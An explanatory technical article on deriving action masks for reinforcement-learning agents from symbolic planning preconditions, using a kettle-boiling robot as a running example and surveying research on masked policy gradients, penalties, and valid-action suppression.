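# Action masking from symbolic precondition models in reinforcement learning

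## Planning models, preconditions and action masks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. An action mask marks each action as allowed or blocked in the agent's current state, and the agent chooses only among the allowed ones. A designer can write the mask by hand or derive it from a planning model, which is a symbolic description of a domain. The model lists the domain's actions and each action's preconditions, the conditions that must hold before the agent may take it.

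Suppose a kitchen robot has to boil water, and its planning model requires water in the kettle before the robot lights the hob. A mask built from that model prevents the robot from lighting the hob under an empty kettle, even at the start of training, when it would otherwise pick actions more or less at random. Researchers often present masking as a safety measure because of cases like this. The protection depends on whether somebody wrote the right condition into the model and whether the robot can tell a full kettle from an empty one.

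### Reinforcement learning

Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R, s₀, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. R gives the reward for that step, and s₀ is the starting state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

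An agent chooses actions using its policy, π(a | s), which gives a probability for each action in each state. It learns by adjusting the policy to raise the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) stress that the agent has no access to the transition probabilities or the reward function and must learn from its own interactions. Without outside guidance, it therefore finds out that an action is bad by taking it. Engineers can attach a large penalty to such actions, and Stappert and colleagues acknowledge that this generally works, but the policy still performs invalid actions during training. A mask removes those actions before the agent chooses.

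### Planning models

The format of most planning models goes back to STRIPS, a problem solver that Nilsson and Fikes described in *STRIPS* (1970) for a robot that navigates and rearranges objects. Each action in the model, called an operator, has a name with parameters, a precondition formula and two lists of effects. The add list contains statements that become true, and the delete list contains statements that the system can no longer rely on. Anything on neither list stays unchanged, so the modeller need not state that a robot crossing the room leaves the boxes where they are.

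PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, gave planners a common notation for such models. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, set it out in a manual for a planning competition. In PDDL, an action schema for lighting a hob could read:

```
(:action light_hob
   :parameters (?k - kettle ?h - hob)
   :precondition (and (on_hob ?k ?h) (has_water ?k))
   :effect (and (lit ?h) (boiled ?k)))
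```

The first line names the action, and the second declares its parameters. Each variable starts with a question mark, and the word after the dash gives its type, so `?k` stands for any kettle and `?h` for any hob. The text is therefore a schema, or template, with one concrete action for every pair of kettle and hob, so a kitchen with three kettles and two hobs has six concrete actions.

The third line is the precondition. It contains two predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the state, and `and` requires both to be true. The kettle must be on this hob and have water in it. The last line lists the effects, with `not` in front of any statement the action makes false. Classical planning treats an action as one indivisible step, so the schema lists `boiled` as an immediate effect, even though real water takes minutes to boil. This simplification does not affect a mask, which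 depends only on the third line.

In the set notation of Illanes and colleagues, a planning state is the set of all true propositions, and an action consists of sets of positive and negative preconditions (pre⁺ and pre⁻) and positive and negative effects (eff⁺ and eff⁻). The action is applicable in a planning state P when pre⁺ ⊆ P and pre⁻ ∩ P = ∅, meaning that all of its positive preconditions are true and none of its negative preconditions are, so an action without preconditions is always applicable. Taking an applicable action in P leads to the planning state (P \ eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺.

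With a single kettle and a single hob, each schema yields one action and the parameters can go. The kitchen robot then needs five predicates (`on_hob`, `has_water`, `lit`, `boiled` and `door_open`) and has six actions:

| Action | Correct preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| `fill` | none | `has_water` becomes true, `boiled` false; the robot uses a jug, so the kettle can stand anywhere |
| `place_on_hob` | none | `on_hob` becomes true |
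| `light_hob` | `on_hob`, `has_water` | `lit` becomes true, and `boiled` some minutes later |
| `turn_off` | `lit` | `lit` becomes false |
| `pour` | `boiled` | one cup of hot water, which earns the reward; the rest stays in the kettle |
| `leave_kitchen` | `door_open` | the robot is outside and the door locks behind it, which ends the run |

### From preconditions to a mask

An MDP state for a real robot consists of camera images and sensor readings, and a precondition consists of predicates. Symbol grounding is the step that turns the first into truth values for the second. Illanes and colleagues write it as a labelling function L, where L(s) is the set of propositions that are true in state s. If L is correct, the mask follows directly:

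m(s,a) = 1 if pre⁺(a) ⊆ L(s) and pre⁻(a) ∩ L(s) = ∅, and m(s,a) = 0 otherwise.

The allowed set is A(s) = {a : m(s,a) = 1}. Learning software then sets the policy's probability for every other action to zero.

In an example state s₁, the kettle is on the hob and empty, the hob is off, and the door is open, so L(s₁) = {`on_hob`, `door_open`}. The actions `fill` and `place_on_hob` have no preconditions, so each gets a 1. The actions `light_hob`, `turn_off` and `pour` require `has_water`, `lit` and `boiled` respectively, all of which are false, so each gets a 0. The action `leave_kitchen` gets a 1 because the door is open. In the order of the table, the mask is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1).

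Now the robot fills the kettle. In the new state s₂, L(s₂) = {`on_hob`, `has_water`, `door_open`} and the mask is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Only the entry for `light_hob` has changed. The mask still allows `place_on_hob`, although the kettle is already on the hob, and it allows the robot to walk out before boiling the water. The robot has to learn which of the allowed actions are worth taking.

In *Generalized Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas (2020) apply the same restriction by giving the agent a list. At each step, a planning component called a successor-state generator lists all applicable actions, and the policy assigns probability only to those. In their block-stacking domain, the robot can pick up a block only if the block is on the table with nothing on top of it and the robot's arm is empty. Restricting an agent to the steps of a computed plan is stricter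 than masking by preconditions. In s₂, the plan "`light_hob`, then `pour`" allows one action, while the mask allows four.

### Possible and acceptable actions

A precondition can describe what makes an action possible or what makes it acceptable, and modellers rarely record which meaning applies. The condition `door_open` is in the table because a robot cannot drive through a closed door. Somebody added `has_water` to prevent damage, since a robot can light a hob under an empty kettle, but the kettle will burn out. The conditions `on_hob` and `boiled` are not physical necessities either, because a hob will burn with nothing on it and a kettle will pour cold water.

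Ghallab and colleagues designed PDDL with the first meaning in mind. They intended the language to express the "physics" of a domain, including what actions are possible, and gave safety constraints a separate field. Their example of a safety constraint is that a software robot must not delete files without a backup on tape. It comes from *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994), which warns of an agent that deletes irreplaceable documents when told to free disk space. The agent can delete them, but a constraint called `dont-disturb` forbids it to make a given statement false at any step. PDDL's safety constraints are weaker because they permit a violation that the plan repairs before it ends. A plan that lights the hob under a dry kettle and then fills the kettle would satisfy such a constraint.

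A constraint of this kind can also produce a precondition. For the kettle, the constraint is "the hob is off or the kettle has water". Weld and Etzioni's planner checks each effect of a candidate action against each constraint to find when the effect would break it. The effect `lit` breaks this one exactly when `has_water` is false. One way the planner may prevent this is to ensure that `has_water` is true after the action. Since `light_hob` doesn't change the water in the kettle at the moment of ignition, `has_water` must be true beforehand, which is the condition in the table.

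Recent work on masking tends to conflate the two meanings. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) call an action "explorable" in a state if and only if its precondition holds there, and they add in footnotes that actions failing this test may be unsafe, unethical or undesirable. In one of their examples, a Sudoku puzzle, the agent may write a 1 in a cell only if the neighbouring cells contain no 1. This precondition is a rule of the game, since it is physically possible to write the digit anyway.

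A 0 in the mask blocks the action whatever the reason for it, but the reason matters a good deal for finding mistakes. If the modeller forgets `door_open`, the robot bumps into the door and the log records a failure, but if the modeller forgets `has_water`, the hob lights as commanded and the log records a success. Designers who want to keep the reasons separate can write two masks and combine them with a conjunction, which Stappert and colleagues define as allowing an action only if both masks allow it. They also use masks for a third purpose, to impose rules of thumb such as producing at most twice the previous period's demand, and they warn that overly restrictive masks can worsen results.

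### Sound and complete masks

An action is hazardous in a state if taking it there causes the harm that the mask should prevent. In the kitchen that harm is a flame under an empty kettle, so `light_hob` is hazardous whenever the kettle stands on the hob without water. A mask is sound if it blocks every hazardous action, so that m(s,a) = 0 whenever a is hazardous in s. It is complete if it allows every harmless action that the correct preconditions make applicable. Blocking every action is enough for soundness and allowing every action is enough for completeness, but neither gives a useful mask.

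Research on learning planning models from data defines the same terms differently. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024), a learned model is sound if the transitions it allows are a subset of those in the true model, and complete if they are a superset. In *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024) call a model safe if every action it allows is really applicable and has the predicted result, and they note that "safe" has another sense in reinforcement learning. The two senses differ widely in the kettle example. Their algorithm removes a condition from an action's preconditions as soon as the data contain one execution in which that condition was false, so a single recording of a robot lighting the hob under a dry kettle would remove `has_water`. Mordoch and colleagues expect ordinary safety requirements to be handled later,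 during planning, when an accurate model lets the planner predict and avoid bad outcomes. A mask on its own has no such later stage, so it is sound only if the model itself includes the safety conditions.

### Missing, excess and wrong preconditions

A missing precondition is one that the model should require but doesn't, so the mask allows too much. An excess precondition is one that the model requires unnecessarily, so the mask blocks too much. When a precondition is a plain list of conditions, as in the table, the missing conditions are pre\*(a) \ pre(a) and the excess conditions are pre(a) \ pre\*(a), where pre\*(a) is the correct list and pre(a) is the written one. PDDL also permits formulas with "or" and quantifiers. If φ is the written formula and φ\* the correct one, the mask wrongly allows the action in states where φ is true and φ\* is false, and wrongly blocks it in states where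 φ\* is true and φ is false.

If `has_water` is missing from `light_hob`, the entry for `light_hob` in s₁ changes from 0 to 1 and the mask is no longer sound. If `boiled` is missing, the robot may pour cold water, which is pointless, but the mask stays sound because nothing burns. An excess condition can make the mask incomplete. For example, if the model allows `turn_off` only when `lit` and `boiled` are both true, the robot cannot turn the hob off while the water is heating.

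Missing conditions are hard to spot by reading because there is no faulty line to notice. *Text2World* (2025) lists them among the semantic errors in planning models written by language models, and gives the example of unlocking a door without holding a key. In the paper's experiments, a language model judging whether generated domains contained semantic errors of any kind was right 55% of the time, close to chance.

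A wrong precondition, where the modeller has put one condition in place of another, needs no category of its own. It is one missing condition plus one excess condition. Say the modeller was thinking of ventilation and wrote `door_open` for `light_hob` where `has_water` belongs. With the kettle on the hob, four cases arise:

| `has_water` | `door_open` | Correct mask | Written mask | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
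| true | true | 1 | 1 | agreement |
| true | false | 1 | 0 | blocks a harmless action |
| false | true | 0 | 1 | allows a hazardous action |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | agreement |

The missing `has_water` causes the error in the third row, and the extra `door_open` causes the error in the second. If the modeller had instead written "not `has_water`", the mask would be wrong in all four rows.

Repairing the swap takes two steps as well. In *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), language models propose single edits to flawed domains, each adding or removing one precondition or effect. Some of the models also receive test plans. A positive plan must run to its goal, so it reveals excess conditions that block a step. A negative plan must fail at a marked step, so it reveals a missing condition when that step succeeds. The choice of test states matters, though. If the positive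 plan for the kettle starts with the door open and the negative plan with the door closed, the ventilation model passes both.

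## How preconditions become a mask on the policy

The kitchen robot's software computes a new mask before every action, because each action can change which preconditions hold. In state s₁, the camera shows a kettle on the hob, and a scale under the hob reads the weight of an empty kettle. The gas valve is closed, the thermometer reads 20 °C and a switch in the door frame shows that the door is open. From these readings, the grounding step sets `on_hob` and `door_open` to true and the other three predicates to false. The software then inserts the available objects into each action schema, which is trivial with one kettle and one hob, and evaluates the preconditions. The resulting mask is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), as before.

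The policy network, meanwhile, gives a probability to all six actions. The software multiplies each probability by its mask entry and divides by the total that remains:

π_m(a | s) = π(a | s) · m(s,a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · m(s,b)

With invented probabilities for a barely trained robot, the calculation in s₁ looks like this:

| Action | Before masking | Mask | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fill` | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |
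| `place_on_hob` | 0.20 | 1 | 0.50 |
| `light_hob` | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| `turn_off` | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| `pour` | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| `leave_kitchen` | 0.10 | 1 | 0.25 |

The allowed actions had a combined probability of 0.40, so the software divides each of their probabilities by 0.40. `place_on_hob` is still twice as likely as `fill`. The robot draws its action using the probabilities in the last column. During training, the software also stores the mask with each recorded step because the learning update needs it.

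Han and colleagues use the same formula with a grounding step that the agent learns. Their 5×5 Sudoku board has 125 propositions and 125 actions, one of each for every digit in every cell. A neural network takes in a 140×140-pixel image of the board, and a logical circuit turns the network's output into probabilities for the combinations of truth values that obey the rules. The software takes the most likely combination as the current state and checks every precondition against it, so any error in that combination carries over into the mask.

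### Listing the applicable actions

Filling in the schemas takes much more computation as the number of objects grows, because a schema with k parameters has nᵏ instances in a kitchen with n objects. Suppose the robot also has an action `move(?item, ?from, ?to)`, which requires that the item is at `?from` and that `?to` is free. With 5 items and 15 places, there are 20 objects and 20³ = 8,000 ways to fill the three parameters. Doubling the number of objects would multiply this by eight. Types rule out instances such as moving a shelf into a cup, which leaves 5 × 15 × 15 = 1,125 actions. In any one state, each item is in only one place, so if 10 places are free, only 5 × 10 = 50 of these actions are applicable.

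A computer can easily check 1,125 preconditions at every step, but in larger domains the full list of instantiated actions may not fit into memory (*Lifted Successor Generation in Numeric Planning*, 2025). A planner's successor generator finds the applicable actions without building that list first.

One kind of successor generator treats the precondition as a database query. The state contains a 5-row table of items and their places and a 10-row table of free places. Joining the two tables gives the 50 applicable actions directly. According to *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026), the weakness of this method is that joins can create very large intermediate tables even when few actions are applicable.

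Ståhlberg proposed a graph method in 2023 as an alternative. Each node of the graph is one choice of object for one parameter, such as "`?item` is the kettle" or "`?from` is the sink". An edge connects two choices for different parameters unless a precondition rules out the pair, so these two nodes are connected only if the kettle is in the sink. Any three nodes all connected to each other, one for each parameter, form a candidate action. If no predicate has more than two arguments, every candidate is applicable, because checking the pairs covers every precondition. Predicates with more arguments need a separate check at the end.

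A standard policy network has a fixed number of outputs. It would need 1,125 for `move`, and the mask would block 1,075 of them in the state above. Rivlin and colleagues avoid this limit with a network that scores each applicable action from a description of its effects, so the same network works with any number of objects.

Checking even a single precondition can take a lot of computation. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) gives the example of designing a building, where each action refines the design and engineers may need extensive simulations to check whether the result meets the project's constraints. A different problem arises if the robot can set the gas valve to any position between closed and fully open, because the possible actions can no longer be listed and marked with ones and zeros. For continuous actions like these, *Excluding the Irrelevant*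 (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the allowed actions as a region and confines the policy to it.

### Masking a softmax policy

Most policy networks output a score for each action, called a logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Software usually applies the mask before the softmax, by replacing the logit of each blocked action with a large negative number M, such as −10⁸. The exponential of −10⁸ is so small that a computer rounds it to zero, so blocked actions get zero probability and the probabilities of the allowed actions add up to 1. Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* that replacing the logits with negative infinity gives the same policy as multiplying the probabilities by the mask and rescaling them.

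*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses an example with four actions, a₀ to a₃, whose logits are all 1.0. The softmax gives each action a probability of 0.25. If a₂ is invalid, masking replaces its logit with a large negative number M, and the probabilities become (0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33).

The mask also changes what the agent learns. Policy-gradient methods adjust the network's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected return:

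∇J = E[Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) Gₜ]

Here Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t onward. In the example, the parameters are the four logits. The agent takes a₀, receives a reward of 1, and the run ends. For a softmax, the derivative of log π(a₀) is 1 − π(a₀) with respect to a₀'s own logit and −π(aᵢ) with respect to each of the others. Without a mask, the gradient is therefore (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), and the update makes a₀ more likely and the other actions less likely. With the mask, it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The entry for a₂ is 0 because M replaces a₂'s logit, so changing that logit does not affect the probabilities.

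This is still a proper policy gradient, even though the mask comes from outside the network. The policy gradient theorem, which justifies the formula for ∇J, requires a policy that is differentiable in its parameters. Huang and Ontañón treat the mask as part of the policy and show that the result meets this requirement. In any given state, masking either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with the constant M. Both operations and the softmax are differentiable, so the masked policy is too. By the theorem, the gradient above is therefore the gradient of the masked policy's expected return.

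This argument holds only if the mask depends on the state but not on θ. A mask from handwritten preconditions meets this requirement, and Han and colleagues meet it by keeping their grounding network fixed whenever they update the policy. The gradient is valid even if the mask is wrong. If somebody left `has_water` out of the preconditions of `light_hob`, the mask would let the robot light the hob under an empty kettle, and the robot would have to learn from the damage to avoid doing so.

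A programmer can also sample actions from the masked policy but compute the gradient from the unmasked probabilities. Huang and Ontañón call this naive masking and found it less stable. On the largest map in their experiments, agents trained this way needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents trained with the masked gradient. Hou and colleagues, however, got a higher final average return with the naive gradient, almost 40 compared with 34 for the masked one. They also show that the two gradients differ by a term that shifts the probabilities of the blocked actions.

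That extra term weights each step by the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. Exact advantages average to zero over the masked policy's choices, so the term would too. The two studies therefore disagree about how naive masking behaves with estimated advantages, and the mathematics does not rule the method out.

### Masked learning targets

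Q-learning and other value-based methods have no softmax to mask. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the discounted reward it can collect after taking action a in state s, and it normally picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the estimate towards a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum over a′ ∈ A(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step and A(s′) is the set of actions allowed in the next state, s′. The agent therefore needs the mask for s to choose its action and the mask for s′ to compute the target.

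Implementers can easily forget to apply the mask when computing the Q-learning target. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (2020) shows the consequence with a small example. One route from the start leads to a reward of 3, but only through a forbidden state, and another leads to a reward of 2. An agent that ignores the constraint while learning sets off along the first route. The mask then stops it just before the forbidden state, where the best remaining option gives a reward of 1. If the targets include only allowed actions, the agent learns that the first route yields only 1 and takes the second. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) uses the same target for agents that learn by imitating a demonstrator.

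That agent had at least learned a true value for the forbidden route, but an agent masked from its first step may have no realistic value for a blocked action. The kitchen robot never lights the hob under a dry kettle, so no experience ever corrects its estimate of Q(s₁, `light_hob`), and a neural network can produce any number there. Suppose it produces 5, while the best allowed action, `fill`, is worth 2. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the target for a step into s₁ is 4.5 without the mask, instead of 1.8 with it. The robot then learns to seek out s₁ because of an action it can't take there.

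Some programs multiply the rewards by the mask instead, so that a blocked action earns 0. In the formal model of Reboul and colleagues, a blocked action also leads to a "cemetery" state in which the agent earns nothing more. This works because rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, so a blocked action is never worth more than an allowed one. If the kitchen robot lost a point for every minute it took, a blocked action worth 0 could look like the best choice. The software would then have to leave blocked actions out of the maximum.

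### States with no allowed action

None of these calculations works properly if every mask entry is 0. This can't happen in the kitchen, because `fill` and `place_on_hob` have no preconditions. But a modeller might add conditions to prevent pointless repetition, so that `fill` requires an empty kettle, `place_on_hob` requires a kettle that is off the hob, and `light_hob` requires an unlit hob. Suppose `turn_off` also has the excess condition `boiled`. The mask is then (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) while the water is heating and the door is closed.

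When the mask blocks all six actions, the robot's behavior depends on how the mask is implemented. Rescaling the probabilities means dividing zero by zero, which crashes the program or fills it with invalid numbers. Replacing the logits gives every action the same logit M, so the softmax assigns each a probability of 1/6 and the robot picks a blocked action at random. In Q-learning, common library functions return the first entry when all values are equal, so the robot would pour more water into a full kettle. The random choice is probably the least safe outcome, since any action can follow and no error message appears.

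Hou and colleagues mention a game unit that is surrounded and has no valid move. They propose adding an action that does nothing and is always allowed. For the robot this would be `wait`, which is correct while water heats. The modeller still has to consider whether waiting is harmless in every state, since the flame keeps burning. The software could also end the run or call a person. In any case it should log the event, because an empty mask may indicate an excess precondition.

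### Masks compared with penalties

In theory, a large enough penalty has the same effect as a mask. *VAM* (2026), a case study on chess, explains that a finite penalty discourages forbidden actions, and that as the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives them a probability of zero. This equivalence applies only to the policy at the end of learning, after the agent has tried the forbidden actions.

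Huang and Ontañón compared the two methods in 2020 in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent commands a worker and a base on a square map. It earns one point when the worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it back. To give an order, the agent must choose the map cell of the unit that will carry it out. Usually only two cells are valid, so a random choice is valid one time in 8 on the 4×4 map and one time in 288 on the 24×24 map. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the results are averages over four random seeds. The penalties for an invalid action were 0, −0.01, −0.1 and −1, and the last column of the table gives the best result among them.

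| Map | Return with masking | Training time needed to solve the task with masking | Best return with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40 | 8.67% | 40 |
| 10×10 | 40 | 11.13% | 0.5 |
| 16×16 | 40 | 11.47% | 1 |
| 24×24 | 40 | 18.38% | 0.5 |

Masking solved the task on every map, while every penalty failed on maps of 10×10 and larger. The experiment used only four seeds, but the gap is very large. Larger penalties didn't help. With a penalty of −1 on the smallest map, the agents learned to avoid invalid actions but harvested nothing, which Huang and Ontañón attribute to discouraged exploration. An invalid action in this game has no effect beyond the penalty, so the experiment measures how fast agents learn, not how much damage they do while learning.

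The mask in this experiment covered only two of the eight components of a µRTS action, the unit to command and the target of an attack. It didn't cover the type of action or its direction, so the agent could still send a worker to harvest in the wrong direction. Splitting actions into components keeps the network small, with 1,188 outputs on the largest map instead of about 3 billion. But the network picks the components independently, so separate masks can't enforce a precondition that links two of them. With `move`, for example, they couldn't ensure that the chosen item is at the chosen `?from`.

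Hou and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023 with twice as many training steps, and penalties did better than in the 2020 study. Agents trained with a penalty of −0.01 reached a return of more than 30 on both the 4×4 and the 10×10 map, and beat standard masking on the smaller one. They still achieved little on the two larger maps. Too little training may therefore partly explain the 2020 failure at 10×10.

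The Sudoku results also depend on board size. Han and colleagues compared their learned mask with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts the penalty weight during training. Both reached a final reward of 1.3 on a 2×2 board, but on a 5×5 board the masked agent reached 2.7 and the penalised agent −5.3. The penalised agent broke a rule in every training episode, while the masked agent, whose mask was still imperfect during learning, did so in 4.3%.

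*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why unmasked agents learn slowly. In the kitchen, `pour` is useful only once the water has boiled. An unmasked robot tries it many times with a cold kettle and gains nothing, so each update makes `pour` less likely. Because the network uses the same parameters for all states, `pour` also becomes less likely in states the robot has never visited, including the one where the water has boiled. A mask prevents this because the logit of a blocked action has a gradient of zero.

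Zabounidis and colleagues prove that an action's probability can shrink exponentially before the agent first reaches a state where the action is valid. The proof assumes that the action, when invalid, is always worse than some valid one, and that the network represents visited and unvisited states similarly. It covers only policies whose logits are linear in fixed features, but they also measured the required similarity in deep networks. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, the probability of descending when at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of unmasked training.

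The unmasked agents in Craftax recovered later, though. With the strongest of three network designs, the final return was 45.6 with a mask and 43.9 without, and in the simpler Craftax-Classic the unmasked agent scored slightly higher, 19.2 against 18.9. Both games have a built-in function that returns the valid actions, so the masks in this comparison were correct.

Reboul and colleagues criticise penalties for a different reason. Whether an action is valid is fixed, so the agent can learn it from one attempt, but rewards are noisy and the agent has to average them over many attempts. A penalty mixes validity into the reward, so the agent learns slowly what it could have recorded after one attempt. Penalties remain the usual method when nobody can compute the mask in advance, because the software only has to recognise an invalid action after the agent has taken it.

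## Masking during training, at run time, or both

A mask can be active while the kitchen robot trains, while it works in a real kitchen, or both. The choice affects how quickly the robot learns and what it does if the mask is ever missing. Engineers can't always choose freely. A simulator can report exactly whether the kettle contains water, but a real kitchen may have no scale under the hob to detect it, so a mask that depends on this fact may work only in training. A company may also want to add a mask to a policy it has already trained, when only run-time masking is possible.

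### The same preconditions in three places

In *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026) tested three ways of using the same handwritten preconditions. Their verifier corrects a trained policy only at run time. Their enforcer applies the preconditions during training as well. Their learned copy is part of the neural network. It receives the truth values of the predicates and learns to predict whether each action's preconditions are true. Nothing outside the network checks its choices at run time, so the network can choose an action whose preconditions are false.

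The first test used a maze from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent has to find a key hidden in a box, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a ball in the next room. It sees only the 7×7 cells in front of it and gets no reward until it completes the task. Each agent trained for 10 million steps.

| Version | Preconditions applied | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | nowhere | 88.8% ± 6.1 |
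| Verifier | at run time | 90.0% ± 8.4 |
| Enforcer | in training and at run time | 98.2% ± 0.3 |
| Learned copy | inside the network | 93.8% ± 7.3 |

The verifier's gain of 1.2 points is much smaller than the spreads, so the experiment doesn't show that it helped. The learned copy's results also overlap with the baseline's. Only the enforcer clearly outperformed the baseline, and its results varied far less.

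In the second test, called Fetch, a simulated robot arm grasps a cube and holds it at a target. The baseline succeeded about 97% of the time, and all three versions ended at the same level. The enforcer and the learned copy reached that level after roughly 100,000 steps instead of 250,000, which Oswald and colleagues describe as about twice as fast. The verifier can't speed up learning because it is used only after training.

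The third test was a taxi task on a map of 741 street junctions in New York. On trips to and from places that had not been training goals, the verifier reached 70.8% ± 2.2, the enforcer 68.4% ± 4.4, and the learned copy 64.0% ± 2.1 despite six times as much training. This test had no baseline because the policy controlled only the driving, and the preconditions determined when to pick up and drop off the passenger.

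In all the tests, the verifier and the enforcer take actions themselves as well as masking the policy's. If the policy proposes no manipulation and the preconditions of exactly one are true, the verifier carries it out. The enforcer controls all manipulation, closing the gripper as soon as the preconditions for grasping hold, so the policy learns only where to move. None of the tests included a version that only blocked actions, so the results don't show how much of the enforcer's lead came from blocking and how much from acting at the right moment.

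Automatic firing also needs preconditions that specify when an action is useful, as well as when it is permissible. In the kitchen model, `fill` has no preconditions, so an enforcer would top up the kettle at every step. Oswald and colleagues use subgoals to specify when an action is useful. Their grasp action requires open fingers, an empty gripper and the subgoal of having reached the block.

An error in the model would therefore affect a mask and an enforcer differently. If `has_water` is missing from the preconditions of `light_hob`, a mask only permits the robot to light the hob under a dry kettle, while an enforcer would light it every time the robot put an empty kettle down. Oswald and colleagues did not test an incorrect model. They state that the enforcer needs a correct specification, and their guarantee that no action fires illegally holds only if the model is valid and the grounding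 is correct.

A filter that replaces the agent's action can also cause the learning software to attribute an outcome to the wrong action. If the robot proposes lighting the hob and the filter makes it fill the kettle instead, software that trains on the proposed action will assign the outcome of filling the kettle to lighting the hob. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises training the value estimate on the executed action. With an ordinary mask, the proposed and executed actions are always the same because the agent chooses only from allowed actions.

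### Why unmasked training suppresses valid actions

One reason to apply preconditions during training is to avoid suppression, in which a robot that keeps trying `pour` with cold water becomes less likely to pour hot water too. Zabounidis and colleagues prove a bound on this effect.

Take an action a that is invalid in every state the agent has visited so far, and a state s\* where a is valid but which the agent has not yet reached. There are n actions, and at the start all of them are equally likely in s\*. The network describes each state by a list of numbers φ(s), its features, and each action's logit is a weighted sum of these features. The theorem has two conditions:

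1. In every visited state, a is worse than the best valid action by some positive margin.
2. The features of s\* overlap with those of the visited states, in the sense that φ(s\*)ᵀ E[c(s) φ(s)] > 0. The weight c(s) is the probability of a in s multiplied by the size of its (negative) advantage there.

Under these conditions, each update lowers the logit of a in s\* by κ = η φ(s\*)ᵀ E[c(s) φ(s)], where η is the learning rate. If K is the sum of these reductions over T updates, then

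π_T(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K) / n

The proof uses the fact that the changes to the logits in s\* sum to zero at every update, so any decrease in a's logit is matched by an equal total increase in the others. The softmax denominator therefore can't fall below its starting value, while the exponential for a has shrunk by a factor of e^(−K).

With six actions, `pour` starts at a probability of 1/6, or 0.167. If 500 updates each lower its logit in the boiled state by 0.01, K is 5 and the probability is at most 0.0011, so a robot that has hot water would pour it at most about once in 900 action choices. The bound falls exponentially in K but not in the number of updates, because the weight c(s) contains the probability of `pour` in the visited states, and each reduction gets smaller as that probability falls.

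The first condition holds for actions that achieve nothing, such as pouring cold water, when every wasted step delays the reward. It may fail for hazardous actions. If the reward does not penalize burning out the kettle, and the robot gets its cup of water sooner by heating the kettle before filling it, unmasked training would make the robot more likely to light the hob under a dry kettle.

Zabounidis and colleagues checked the second condition in deep networks by comparing activations in the layer before the output between states where an action was valid and states where it was not. The correlation stayed between 0.4 and 0.8. In Craftax, the probability of descending a staircase stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million of the billion training steps. Suppression also occurred in MiniHack, a dungeon game with 11 actions, where the probability of opening a door dropped from 0.09 to below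 0.001.

A common remedy is an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the probabilities spread out. In theory, it keeps the probability at or above exp(−r_max / (β(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest reward and β is the size of the bonus. With the settings for the strongest network in Craftax (β = 0.002 and γ = 0.999), this bound is e^(−500,000) even for a maximum reward of 1, which is too small to offer practical protection.

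The agents in Craftax relearned the action once they had reached enough staircases, so suppression mostly delayed their learning. With a mask, the final return rose from 26.9 to 30.4 for the simplest network and from 36.7 to 38.3 for a recurrent network.

### What the network learns about blocked actions

Since the logit of a blocked action gets no gradient, nothing in a blocked state teaches the network that the action is bad there.

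Training with a mask can even raise the logit of an invalid action, which is the reverse of suppression. In state s₂ a kettle of water is on the hob, `light_hob` leads to the reward, and each update raises its logit. State s₁ differs only in that the kettle is empty. The network uses the same parameters for both states, so the logit of `light_hob` probably rises in s₁ too, and the mask stops any update there from pushing it back down. The robot never lights the hob in s₁, but only because the mask sets the action's probability to zero.

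Measurements in Craftax agree with this account. Early in masked training, the network's output before masking gave descending a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states without a usable staircase. Trying to descend there only wastes a turn, but the Craftax mask also blocks steps into lava, so an agent trained with it gets no experience of what lava does.

### Removing the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues report that, with the strongest network, agents trained only with the true mask scored 45.6 in Craftax when the mask was available and −0.9 when it was not.

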